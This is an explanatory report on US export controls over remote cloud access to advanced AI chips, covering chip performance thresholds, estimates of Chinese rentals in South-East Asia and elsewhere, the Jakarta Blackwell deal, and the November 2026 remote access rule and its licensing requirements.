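# International coordination of export controls on cloud access to AI chips

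## What are export controls, and why can a rented chip escape them?

An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. Governments first used such laws to keep weapons and their ingredients from adversaries. Much of what they now control, such as machine tools, encryption software and computer chips, is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has controlled exports of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly to keep them from China.

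These chips run in data centres, and a customer can use one without touching it. A cloud provider, a company that rents out computers over a network, can sell a user in Shanghai time on a chip in Malaysia. This is called remote access, and American export law barely regulated it until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use items, then issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) (the "remote access rule"), which extended its licensing to large rentals by Chinese companies. Because the data centres are in other countries, the rule's effect depends a good deal on those countries' governments.

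### How a control works

A chip exporter has to check whether the item is on a control list, where it is going, who will receive it (the end user) and what that person will do with it (the end use). Any of these can trigger a licence requirement, so an ordinary chip that can be shipped freely to most of the world may still need a licence if the buyer builds missiles. BIS gives each item on the list a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and the computers that contain them fall under 4A090.

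End-use controls usually depend on what the exporter knows. The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot escape the controls by ignoring obvious signs.

Export controls still apply after a chip leaves the United States. Kevin Wolf, in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed* (2023), defines them as rules on exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a country, by both American and foreign persons. If a Malaysian firm sends a controlled chip on to China, American law treats the firm much as it would treat an exporter in California.

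Where a licence is necessary, the exporter applies to BIS, and officials judge the application under a published policy. A presumption of denial is a strict policy, while case-by-case review is more open and lets BIS attach conditions to its approval. In January 2026, BIS moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and asked for customer checks to guard against unauthorised remote access (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In a customer check, a provider establishes who its customer is and who owns that customer; banks call this "know your customer".

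BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, while the State Department controls exports of weapons themselves. The Treasury runs financial sanctions, which can forbid services as well as goods.

### How the rules measure a chip

The control list needs a number that separates an AI chip from the processor in a laptop. That number is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put at the centre of the chip controls:

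TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The operations per second advertised on a data sheet therefore already include the factor of two, and only need to be expressed in trillions and multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Chips process shorter numbers faster but less precisely, and multiplying by bit length puts speeds at different precisions on one scale.

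Nvidia rates its B200, a Blackwell-generation data-centre chip, at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. The TPP is the same at 16 bits, where the chip runs half as fast (2,250 × 16 = 36,000). Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip many zeros in the data, but these don't count towards TPP. The strictest category of the control list starts at a TPP of 4,800, and the B200's is 7.5 times that. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also falls into that category if its performance per square millimetre is high enough. This rule covers small, dense chips that a buyer could combine.

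Under the regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, licence applicants add up the TPP of all the chips in an item. A hall with 1,000 B200s therefore has an aggregate TPP of 36 million.

### Country groups and the question of headquarters

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D contains those that call for more caution, with numbered columns for the different reasons. Country Group D:1 covers countries that face stricter licensing for national security reasons, D:4 concerns missile technology, and D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo. A country can appear in several columns, as China does. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose; the chip rules name Macau separately.

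A Chinese company can get round a control based on destination alone by opening a subsidiary in Malaysia and taking delivery there. BIS closed this loophole in November 2023 by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing advanced chips worldwide, and incorporated part of the headquarters control into it. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), exporters were unsure whether the older control still applied until BIS guidance in 2026 confirmed that it did.

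### Why American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Most advanced AI chips never pass through the United States on their way to a data centre. The United States controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends its export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The rule has several versions for different targets, and BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* lists the same elements for each: the American technology or software used, the factory or major equipment that made the product, the product itself, and its destination or the exporter's knowledge of that destination.

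Suppose engineers in California design an AI chip. A factory in Taiwan makes it with machines that depend on American technology, another Taiwanese firm mounts it in a server, and a freight company flies the server to a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The design and the factory's machines supply the American input. The finished chip has a TPP well above the threshold, so it also meets the product test. The destination qualifies too, because the advanced-computing version of the rule now applies worldwide. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept that scope. The chip is therefore "subject to the EAR", which means it falls under the Export Administration Regulations.

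That settles jurisdiction, but not whether a buyer needs a licence. For Johor, that has depended on the buyer and the date. A Chinese company's subsidiary has needed one since November 2023. A Malaysian company could in practice buy without one until November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for Malaysia and four other countries. BIS cited the risk of diversion, which is the movement of a controlled item to a user or place that its licence does not allow. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

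By 2024, export controls applied to a chip shipped from Taiwan to Johor, covered subsidiaries of a parent company in Shanghai, and barred the local owner from re-exporting the chip to China without a licence. These rules governed possession of the chip, but the law treated its use differently.

### Why renting fell outside

The gap goes back to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS (2009) answered a company's question about how the regulations applied to "grid and cloud computing". An advisory opinion applies the agency's rules to the facts that one applicant describes. BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity performs a service rather than shipping or transmitting any commodity, software or technology to the user. The regulations, with some exceptions, do not cover services.

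Two more opinions built on the first. In 2011, BIS said a provider did not need export licences for its foreign technicians who could see controlled data on its network. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) also found no export of software when customers run programs on a remote server without downloading them. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits the 2014 opinion with letting the online software industry grow without treating every customer's session as a possible export. But it stresses that all three opinions were narrow, because they dealt with particular facts and mainly with providers' duties, and BIS never meant them as a full set of rules for cloud computing.

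They were also written for another kind of computing. In 2009 the worry was shared time on a supercomputer or a stray copy of encryption software. When the chip controls arrived in 2022, a Chinese company barred from buying an AI chip could generally still rent the same chip in a third country or in the United States under the old reading. Cloud companies had by then built their compliance practices around that reading, and Wise (2026) warned that changing it could disrupt practices nearly two decades old.

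The 2009 letter left BIS one way to govern remote use, which was to attach conditions to the hardware. If a computer had gone abroad under a licence or licence exception that restricted who could log in, the owner still had to follow those restrictions when using the machine to provide an unregulated service. BIS then conceded that such conditions were impractical in a cloud that spreads each job over many indistinguishable machines. The remote access rule also controls the hardware, by requiring a licence for chips destined for certain rentals. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would instead give BIS authority over the access itself.

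### One rental from contract to training run

Imagine that early in 2026 a company in Shanghai wants 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips for three months to train a language model. Its subsidiary in Johor cannot buy them without an American licence. A Malaysian company nearby, with no Chinese owners, has a data centre full of them.

The chips were subject to the EAR when the Malaysian company bought them, but no enforced rule required the seller to get a licence for a Malaysian buyer. The EAR would also cover a sale of the chips to the company's neighbour or a shipment to Shanghai, but a rental contract involves neither.

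The export regulations did not require the provider to ask for the customer's nationality at signing, as BIS said in a 2009 letter. BIS also noted in the letter that Treasury sanctions might separately require a licence for certain places or persons.

Next the provider sends the customer what it needs to log in, and the older law could apply to this step. Sending a controlled program to Shanghai is an export, and so is sending unpublished manuals or technical instructions that fall under the regulations. But software that is freely available to the public is exempt, and the tools for using a cloud are often open-source, as the company behind the 2009 request observed.

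The customer uploads its code and data and starts the run, which uses 2,000 chips with a combined TPP of 72 million for three months. Only data crosses a border, and the older export law barely restricted what the chips were doing unless weapons were involved. An American person needed a licence for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in a D:4 country, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. This rule covered an American cloud company or an American engineer on the staff in Johor, but would do little to restrict a Malaysian firm with Malaysian employees. A provider would also have little reason to know that training a general-purpose language model would directly assist weapons work.

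Finally, the customer downloads the trained model, the set of numerical weights that the run produced. Under the 2009 reasoning, the provider is not the exporter of a user's results, because the user gets the main benefit from sending them. The AI Diffusion Rule placed a control on the weights of some advanced models, but BIS never enforced that control and has since removed it.

A chip's TPP determined whether it could be sold to the company in Shanghai, but the company could rent one such chip or twenty thousand on the same legal terms. The law firm Wiley Rein likewise writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, before November 2026, American export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the hardware would have needed a licence. However, the remote access rule makes assertions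 about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese customers that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

### Acting alone and acting together

The controls described so far are unilateral, meaning that one country writes and applies the rule, even when the foreign direct product rule extends it abroad. The chip controls of October 2022 began this way. A bilateral control rests on an arrangement between two governments, say those of the United States and Malaysia. A plurilateral agreement is among a limited group of countries, usually those that make or host the controlled item. Wolf's example is the controls on Russia that the United States and more than 30 other countries began imposing in March 2022. A multilateral regime is a standing arrangement in which a broad group of countries agrees on common lists. There are four, covering chemical and biological weapons, missiles, nuclear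 goods, and (under the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996) conventional arms and dual-use items.

Wolf judges an export control by whether it is effective and whether it is counterproductive. It is effective if it prevents the targeted users from getting the item from any source, or makes it harder for them to do so. It is counterproductive if foreign competitors take the sales that American firms give up, then use the income to overtake them. A country acting alone can rarely keep a control effective and avoid this harm for long, because it seldom keeps a monopoly over a commercial technology. Wolf therefore argues that allies should impose "the same controls and licensing policies".

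To harmonise controls on rented computing, governments would need to list the same items, measure them in the same way, and require a licence above the same amount of rented computing. If one country set the threshold at 300 B200s and its neighbour set it at 3,000, a customer who wanted 2,000 could avoid needing a licence by renting from a provider in the second country.

They would also need a common definition of a barred customer. American rules depend on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered. A country that considered only where a company is registered would treat the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai firm as Singaporean. Customer checks would have to match too, because a common definition achieves little if one country's providers trace ownership to the ultimate parent and another's accept a registration certificate. Penalties would have to be similarly severe, because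 a provider that stands to earn more from a forbidden contract than it could lose in fines has a reason to sign it, and to set up wherever fines are lowest.

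## How much AI computing do Chinese companies rent abroad, and where?

Outside estimates of how much AI computing Chinese companies rent abroad centre on the equivalent of about a million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022. That would be roughly a quarter to a third of all the AI computing available to them. Only the cloud companies know the actual figure, and they do not publish it. About two-thirds of the rented computing is in South-East Asia, and the rest is in Australia, Europe, the United States and other parts of Asia.

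### What the estimates count

Researchers compare different chips by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations by that of an H100. By this measure, a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The measure leaves out memory, which matters a great deal for inference (running a finished model for users).

The most detailed count, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from the first half of 2026, adds up the chips available to Chinese companies by every route.

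| Source of computing | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk estimated remote access by listing large clusters that Chinese companies had built abroad and giving each a range of possible sizes. It added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, based on tender documents and press reports, and a multiplier for undiscovered clusters. A simulation then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges, and the median result was 1,026,000. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor that involves the American cloud company Oracle and ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

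The multiplier is essentially a guess. The four big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing serves Chinese firms. ChinaTalk learned even less about the "neoclouds", smaller companies that mostly rent out AI chips. The total also includes clusters that Chinese companies built for themselves, so it measures remote access rather than strictly rental.

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, worked from the demand side, estimating how much computing China's models need for training and inference. Corvino also arrived at about 2.8 million, without having seen the first result. The agreement is some evidence for the total but little evidence for the split between remote access and everything else, and Corvino concedes that both counts could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

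*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) sets an upper and a lower bound on Chinese rentals. The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025. Excluding chips that went to China or to firms that sell no cloud services left 16 million. Excluding what the leading American AI developers use left 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller buyers left about 9 million. This is how much anyone could rent, Chinese or not, so it is a poor guide to actual Chinese use. The lower bound of 670,000 is based on rentals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if those reports are accurate.

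By ChinaTalk's numbers, remote access supplies about 36% of China's AI computing. Using King's figure of 670,000 instead of ChinaTalk's million lowers the share to 27%. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates the share at 23% for 2026 and thinks it could reach 32% by 2027, according to the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*.

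Epoch AI, the research group whose sales data underlie much of this work, leaves rentals out of its totals for China, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Its customs-based figures also miss rentals abroad because they count chips by location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, but a chip in Johor counts towards Malaysia even if all its users are in Shanghai.

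Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, comes closest to estimating how much computing capacity China would lose if the rentals stopped. The consultancy estimates that American capacity will be 6 times what Chinese firms can use in 2027, and that strict enforcement would raise this to 12 times. But the strict-enforcement scenario combines controls on remote access with a crackdown on smuggling and an end to licences for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, so rental accounts for only part of the difference.

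### Who builds and who rents in South-East Asia

No one has published a count of rented chips by country, but Garcia Herrero estimated on 24 November 2026 that 32% of the data-centre capacity now running in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. That figure counts only known owners and tenants, and would rise to 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. The share is above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand, which implies a lower combined share in Singapore and Indonesia. These percentages cover data centres of every kind, so they cannot be converted into a number of AI chips.

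The gap between 32% and 63% is so wide partly because most data-centre capacity in South-East Asia is leased to tenants. Companies that build data centres for their own use account for 48% of capacity in the United States but only 16% in South-East Asia. The other 84% there is colocation, in which a landlord provides the building, power and cooling and tenants install the servers. The landlord may be an American private equity fund, the server owner a Malaysian company and the user a firm in Beijing, so a government that knows who owns the building may not know who is using the chips.

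Bridge and DayOne, two operators with Chinese ties, hold 35% of the capacity of the ten largest operators. Their main link to China is that ByteDance is a customer. American private equity firms own four of the ten. South-East Asian banks have provided 31% of the $48 billion in syndicated loans for the region's data centres since 2023, and Chinese banks have provided 12%. Garcia Herrero suspects that the 12% figure understates Chinese banks' exposure, because they also lend directly to the large technology companies. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion to a single ByteDance loan.

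Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reported that Chinese operators were still expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia in the summer of 2026. Indonesia had only 580 megawatts of data-centre capacity in July 2026 and wanted to add 1.3 gigawatts, according to The Jakarta Post's *Govt eyes Nvidia investment to increase data center capacity* (2026). Contracted capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor alone grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to research cited in the Chinese magazine Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* ("The risks for Chinese companies of using South-East Asian computing are rising"), which Wallstreetcn carried in August 2026.

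### Why Johor, Singapore and Batam

Chinese companies rent computing abroad mainly for the chips. Washington lets Nvidia sell the H200 to China but not the more powerful Blackwell generation, and Beijing wants data centres at home to favour Chinese processors. According to Asia Times, these two policies are why many Chinese firms look for Nvidia chips in Singapore and Johor. Chinese alternatives are weaker and scarce. Garcia Herrero says the newest Huawei and Cambricon processors perform 55% to 75% below the H100. Feith, in *AI American Dream*, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing as the United States in 2026.

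Singapore was the natural first choice. The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* describes its dense cluster of data centres with low latency, the delay between sending a request and getting an answer. But Singapore has little land or power to spare, and its government largely stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022. Johor, across a narrow strait, and the Indonesian island of Batam, about 20 kilometres away by sea, offered operators cheaper land and room for new power supplies while keeping them close to Singapore's network connections. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA*, a New York Times report on Malaysia by Satariano and Wu (2026), describes how American and Chinese data centres are also putting pressure on local resources.

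Latency seems unlikely to stop Chinese developers from using distant chips for large-scale training, though ChinaTalk suspects it would. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, but they do so over cables inside the data centre. The developer only has to send in the data and collect the model. A round trip between Shantou, on China's southern coast, and Singapore takes about 33 milliseconds, according to *"Experts" wrong again* by the blogger kdwalmsley. One reader of the ChinaTalk article thought China's limits on sending user data abroad were probably the bigger obstacle.

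Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres by November 2025, according to two people with direct knowledge who spoke to the Financial Times (reprinted in The Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, 2025). Data-centre staff told Caijing that many Chinese firms now train models abroad and run them at home, where weaker chips are enough for inference. Getting the training data out of China can be awkward. Asia Times reports that four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data, which they processed on about 300 rented Nvidia servers.

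### The 2,304 chips in Jakarta

The best-documented rental is in Indonesia. The Wall Street Journal uncovered it in an investigation, which the law firm Mayer Brown lists as *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* under 12 November 2025.

Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. The Chinese company Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. The United States had put Inspur on its Entity List in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. Suppliers need a licence to deal with the foreign organisations on that list. Aivres is American, so the listing did not stop Nvidia from supplying it.

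Aivres then sold 32 server racks, each with 72 Blackwell chips (2,304 in total), to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Indosat bought them only after Aivres had found it a customer, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen born in China who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, representatives of Fudan took part in the negotiations, but INF Tech signed the contract. The servers were in place in Jakarta by October 2025.

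Lawyers told the Journal that all this was legal. None of Indosat, INF Tech or Fudan was on the Entity List. INF Tech said that it did no military research and complied with American controls, and Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that American and Chinese customers were subject to the same regulation. Nvidia said that its compliance team had vetted its partners before they received anything. But a former Biden-era Commerce Department official said that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given the government a chance to scrutinise the customers itself, and that without it the government was leaving that work to companies.

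The Journal's summary of its story, which The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2025) reproduces, places the chips in Indonesia. PC Gamer writes that the servers ended up in China, which would have been smuggling, but this appears to be a misreading.

The deal was small compared with ChinaTalk's estimate for remote access. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, it comes to about 5,800 H100-equivalents, and it would take nearly 180 such deals to reach the estimate. Other deals were larger. *Remote Access Security Act*, a post by the data-centre contractor Introl, mentions a $1.2 billion arrangement by the Chinese technology company Tencent.

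### Rental is not smuggling

Smuggling means moving a chip into China without the licence it needs. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* gives a somewhat higher estimate than that study or ChinaTalk. It counts only hardware that physically entered China, and notes that the rules then in force generally allowed Chinese customers to rent computing abroad.

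Renting controlled computing was generally legal, but Caijing's summary of the law in August 2026 listed two exceptions. It could be an offence if a company on an American sanctions list or the Entity List rented without permission, or if a customer used shell companies and false papers to hide who controlled it. Investigators have to establish who the user is before they can tell such cases from lawful ones, which is part of the difficulty with firms such as Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers.

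American officials have sometimes treated the distinction as irrelevant. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, had trained its model on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get around export controls. China's foreign ministry replied that China's progress came from self-reliance and openness, and objected to using technology and trade as political tools. Caijing judged that renting those chips would not by itself have broken the law. The Information reported in *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* that Moonshot later dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, in the week BIS announced the remote access rule.

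Chinese companies also buy chips through foreign subsidiaries, as distinct from renting them. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) traces these purchases to the confusion after Washington stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. The headquarters-based export control covers these chips, but a parent company in China can use them over a network just as a renter would, so estimates of remote access tend to combine owned and rented chips.

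### Beyond South-East Asia

Garcia Herrero reports that two-thirds of China's overseas rental is in South-East Asia. If so, ChinaTalk's median estimate implies that about 340,000 H100-equivalents are elsewhere. In an early example from Australia, Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner, persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for AI servers. In June 2024 Aw's company put more than 300 of them, fitted with H100s, into a data centre in Brisbane. NDTV reported that a company in Beijing was using them three weeks later.

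Garcia Herrero adds that deals in Japan were already under review in November 2026, and that the new rule might also cover ByteDance's data centres in Finland. That month, BIS began to require chip licences for Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, but not for Australia, Japan or Finland, which are all American allies.

Chinese companies may turn to the Gulf next. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) reports that some people in the industry expected more Chinese developers to go to the Middle East, where Nvidia had just agreed to sell hundreds of thousands of chips. Chinese companies have since discussed renting Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, in the Middle East and South-East Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*.

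These businesses are quick to set up because they often sign customers before buying hardware, as in Jakarta. Huang and Lin describe a fund that signed up clients in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. One investor recalled the fund's advice to "move fast before the rules tighten up". Such a fund could place its next servers in any country with spare power and looser rules.

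Chinese companies could also rent computing in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out in May that BIS had few tools to stop them, because selling a chip to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if its parent is foreign. Carnegie suggested that Washington might have had reasons to leave cloud access open: it gave the government a view of what Chinese technology companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud providers and preserved some leverage for later.

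## What does the United States now require of data centres abroad?

Since 19 November 2026, the main provision of the remote access rule has required a company to get an American licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if the company knows that the data centre will rent out large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. A second provision requires a licence for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customers are. The rule also limits how chip designers in certain countries can use foreign factories, and it formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

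BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and which the agency can revise after public comment. Agencies normally publish a draft and invite comments first, but the Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most of BIS's controls, to skip that step. The comment period closes on 19 January 2027. The document is 132 pages long (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

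In a press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Only days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had described Commerce as the department completing the text. Whoever drafted the rule, BIS's staff now have to interpret it and decide the licence applications.

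The week before the rule came out, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster expected Congress to ask close questions about how the administration was handling diversion.

### When a rental needs a licence

The new control on rentals, section 744.24 of the export regulations, applies to the hardware. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that gives a significant amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau.

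The control applies to data centres in any foreign country, because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters. A data centre in Brisbane or Helsinki with a large tenant headquartered in Beijing is covered, as is one in Johor. Johnson's article instead describes the control as covering data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

The control covers the chips and computers in categories 3A090 and 4A090, along with related software and technology. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, when a supplier sells it separately.

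Whether an exporter needs a licence depends partly on what it knows at the time of the transaction. If a server maker is about to ship to a Malaysian cloud company that has already signed a tenant from Shanghai, as Indosat had signed INF Tech before buying its servers, the server maker will probably know of the deal or have good reason to suspect it, and would then need a licence. BIS requires chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers and to look for direct or indirect owners or controlling parties from D:5 countries or Macau.

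The control also covers computing that a data centre provides indirectly. If a provider in Johor rented its chips to a reseller in Singapore, which then rented them to a company in Shenzhen, the Shenzhen company would still count as the customer. The text covers computing supplied "to or for" such a company, so the control would probably also apply if a contractor elsewhere trained a model on the company's behalf.

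The headquarters test does not depend on the founder's nationality. INF Tech's founder is an American citizen, but the company is based in Shanghai, so the control would apply to it. The control would not apply to a start-up that Chinese engineers founded and run from Singapore if it had no parent company in China. This gives Chinese founders a reason to move their headquarters, and data centre operators have to work out whether a move is genuine.

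BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than a presumption of denial. A Chinese company can therefore keep renting large amounts of computing abroad if its provider, or the provider's supplier, persuades BIS to allow it.

### How much computing counts as significant

The threshold is an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the number of H100s that reach it is:

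12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the threshold. A B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so 333 of them total 11,988,000, just below the threshold, and 334 exceed it. Nvidia's GB300, the chip that the White House science adviser accused Moonshot of using in Thailand, runs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore about 60,000, and 200 of them reach the threshold. The threshold will cover smaller clusters as chips improve, unless BIS raises it.

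The best-known rentals were well above this threshold. The 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta have an aggregate TPP of about 83 million if each counts as a B200, nearly seven times the threshold. The Brisbane deployment had more than 300 servers with H100s. If each server held eight chips, as is usual, their aggregate TPP was about 38 million, or three times the threshold.

But TPP measures speed rather than the amount of work done, so a customer with enough time can do a lot of computation on a cluster just below the threshold. If 333 B200s ran for a year at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, a realistic rate for training, they would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is slightly less than the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Developers of the leading models use far more. The TPP threshold therefore seems likely to hinder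 frontier training while still allowing the training of smaller models and a fair amount of inference.

The rule adds up the computing in "linked data centres", which are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's chips across them. If an operator rents a Chinese company 200 B200s in each of two linked halls, each hall accounts for 7.2 million TPP and the total is 14.4 million, so the control applies. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to find out whether BIS might treat the sites as one, and to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

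A customer could still rent 300 B200s from each of several unconnected providers. This would work for inference, because separate groups of chips can serve separate users. It would be a poor way to train a large model, since the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly.

Accounts of the rule differ on whether the threshold applies to each customer or to each data centre. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes computing supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies" and of total access at a data centre. BIS uses both the singular and the plural. If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 200 B200s in the same data centre, neither reaches the threshold alone, but together they pass it. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment to BIS on both the threshold and how to count towards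 it.

### Chips that have already arrived

The rule covers changes of use after export as well as the export itself. Otherwise, a cloud company could buy chips for local customers and take on a Chinese tenant a month later. American export law treats a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country as a transfer, even if the item doesn't move. The owner or operator of a data centre therefore needs a licence if the data centre starts to provide computing above the threshold to a company with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. This applies to whoever has the chips at the time, even if they had no part in the original purchase.

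The 2,000 B200s that the Shanghai company wanted to rent in Johor for three months have a combined TPP of 72 million, six times the threshold. If the Malaysian provider already has the chips, it must now obtain a licence before it switches them to this customer. If it still has to buy them, its supplier needs the licence.

A reexporter also cannot avoid the control by building the chips into a foreign product. Under the de minimis rule in the export regulations, a foreign-made product is usually exempt if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value. A computer system assembled in Malaysia might qualify if American chips made up a fifth of its value. But the remote access rule sets no de minimis level, so the chips remain under control inside the foreign system. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision.

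BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, because TikTok depends on such software. It may be hard to police, because the same chips can rank videos in the evening and train a language model overnight. A provider that relies on the exemption therefore has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

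Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The phrase suggests that BIS would cut off their supply of new chips, which is a serious threat to a growing cloud company but a weaker one to a company that already has all the chips it needs. A separate clause gives some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

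### The licence for five countries

The second licence depends on where the chips are going. BIS considers that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any of these countries or transfer them within one. A Malaysian bank that wants H100s for its own fraud detection needs a licence, even if no Chinese company will use them.

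The rule also restores the older licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are in D:4, so Chinese developers who want to rent chips there will depend on those that BIS has licensed. In allied countries such as Australia and Japan, a local cloud company generally needs a licence only if it plans to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

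Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need the five-country licence if the shipments are reported. Stan writes that the American companies themselves must file monthly reports, but Morrison Foerster, which gives a more detailed legal account, says the duty falls on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips.

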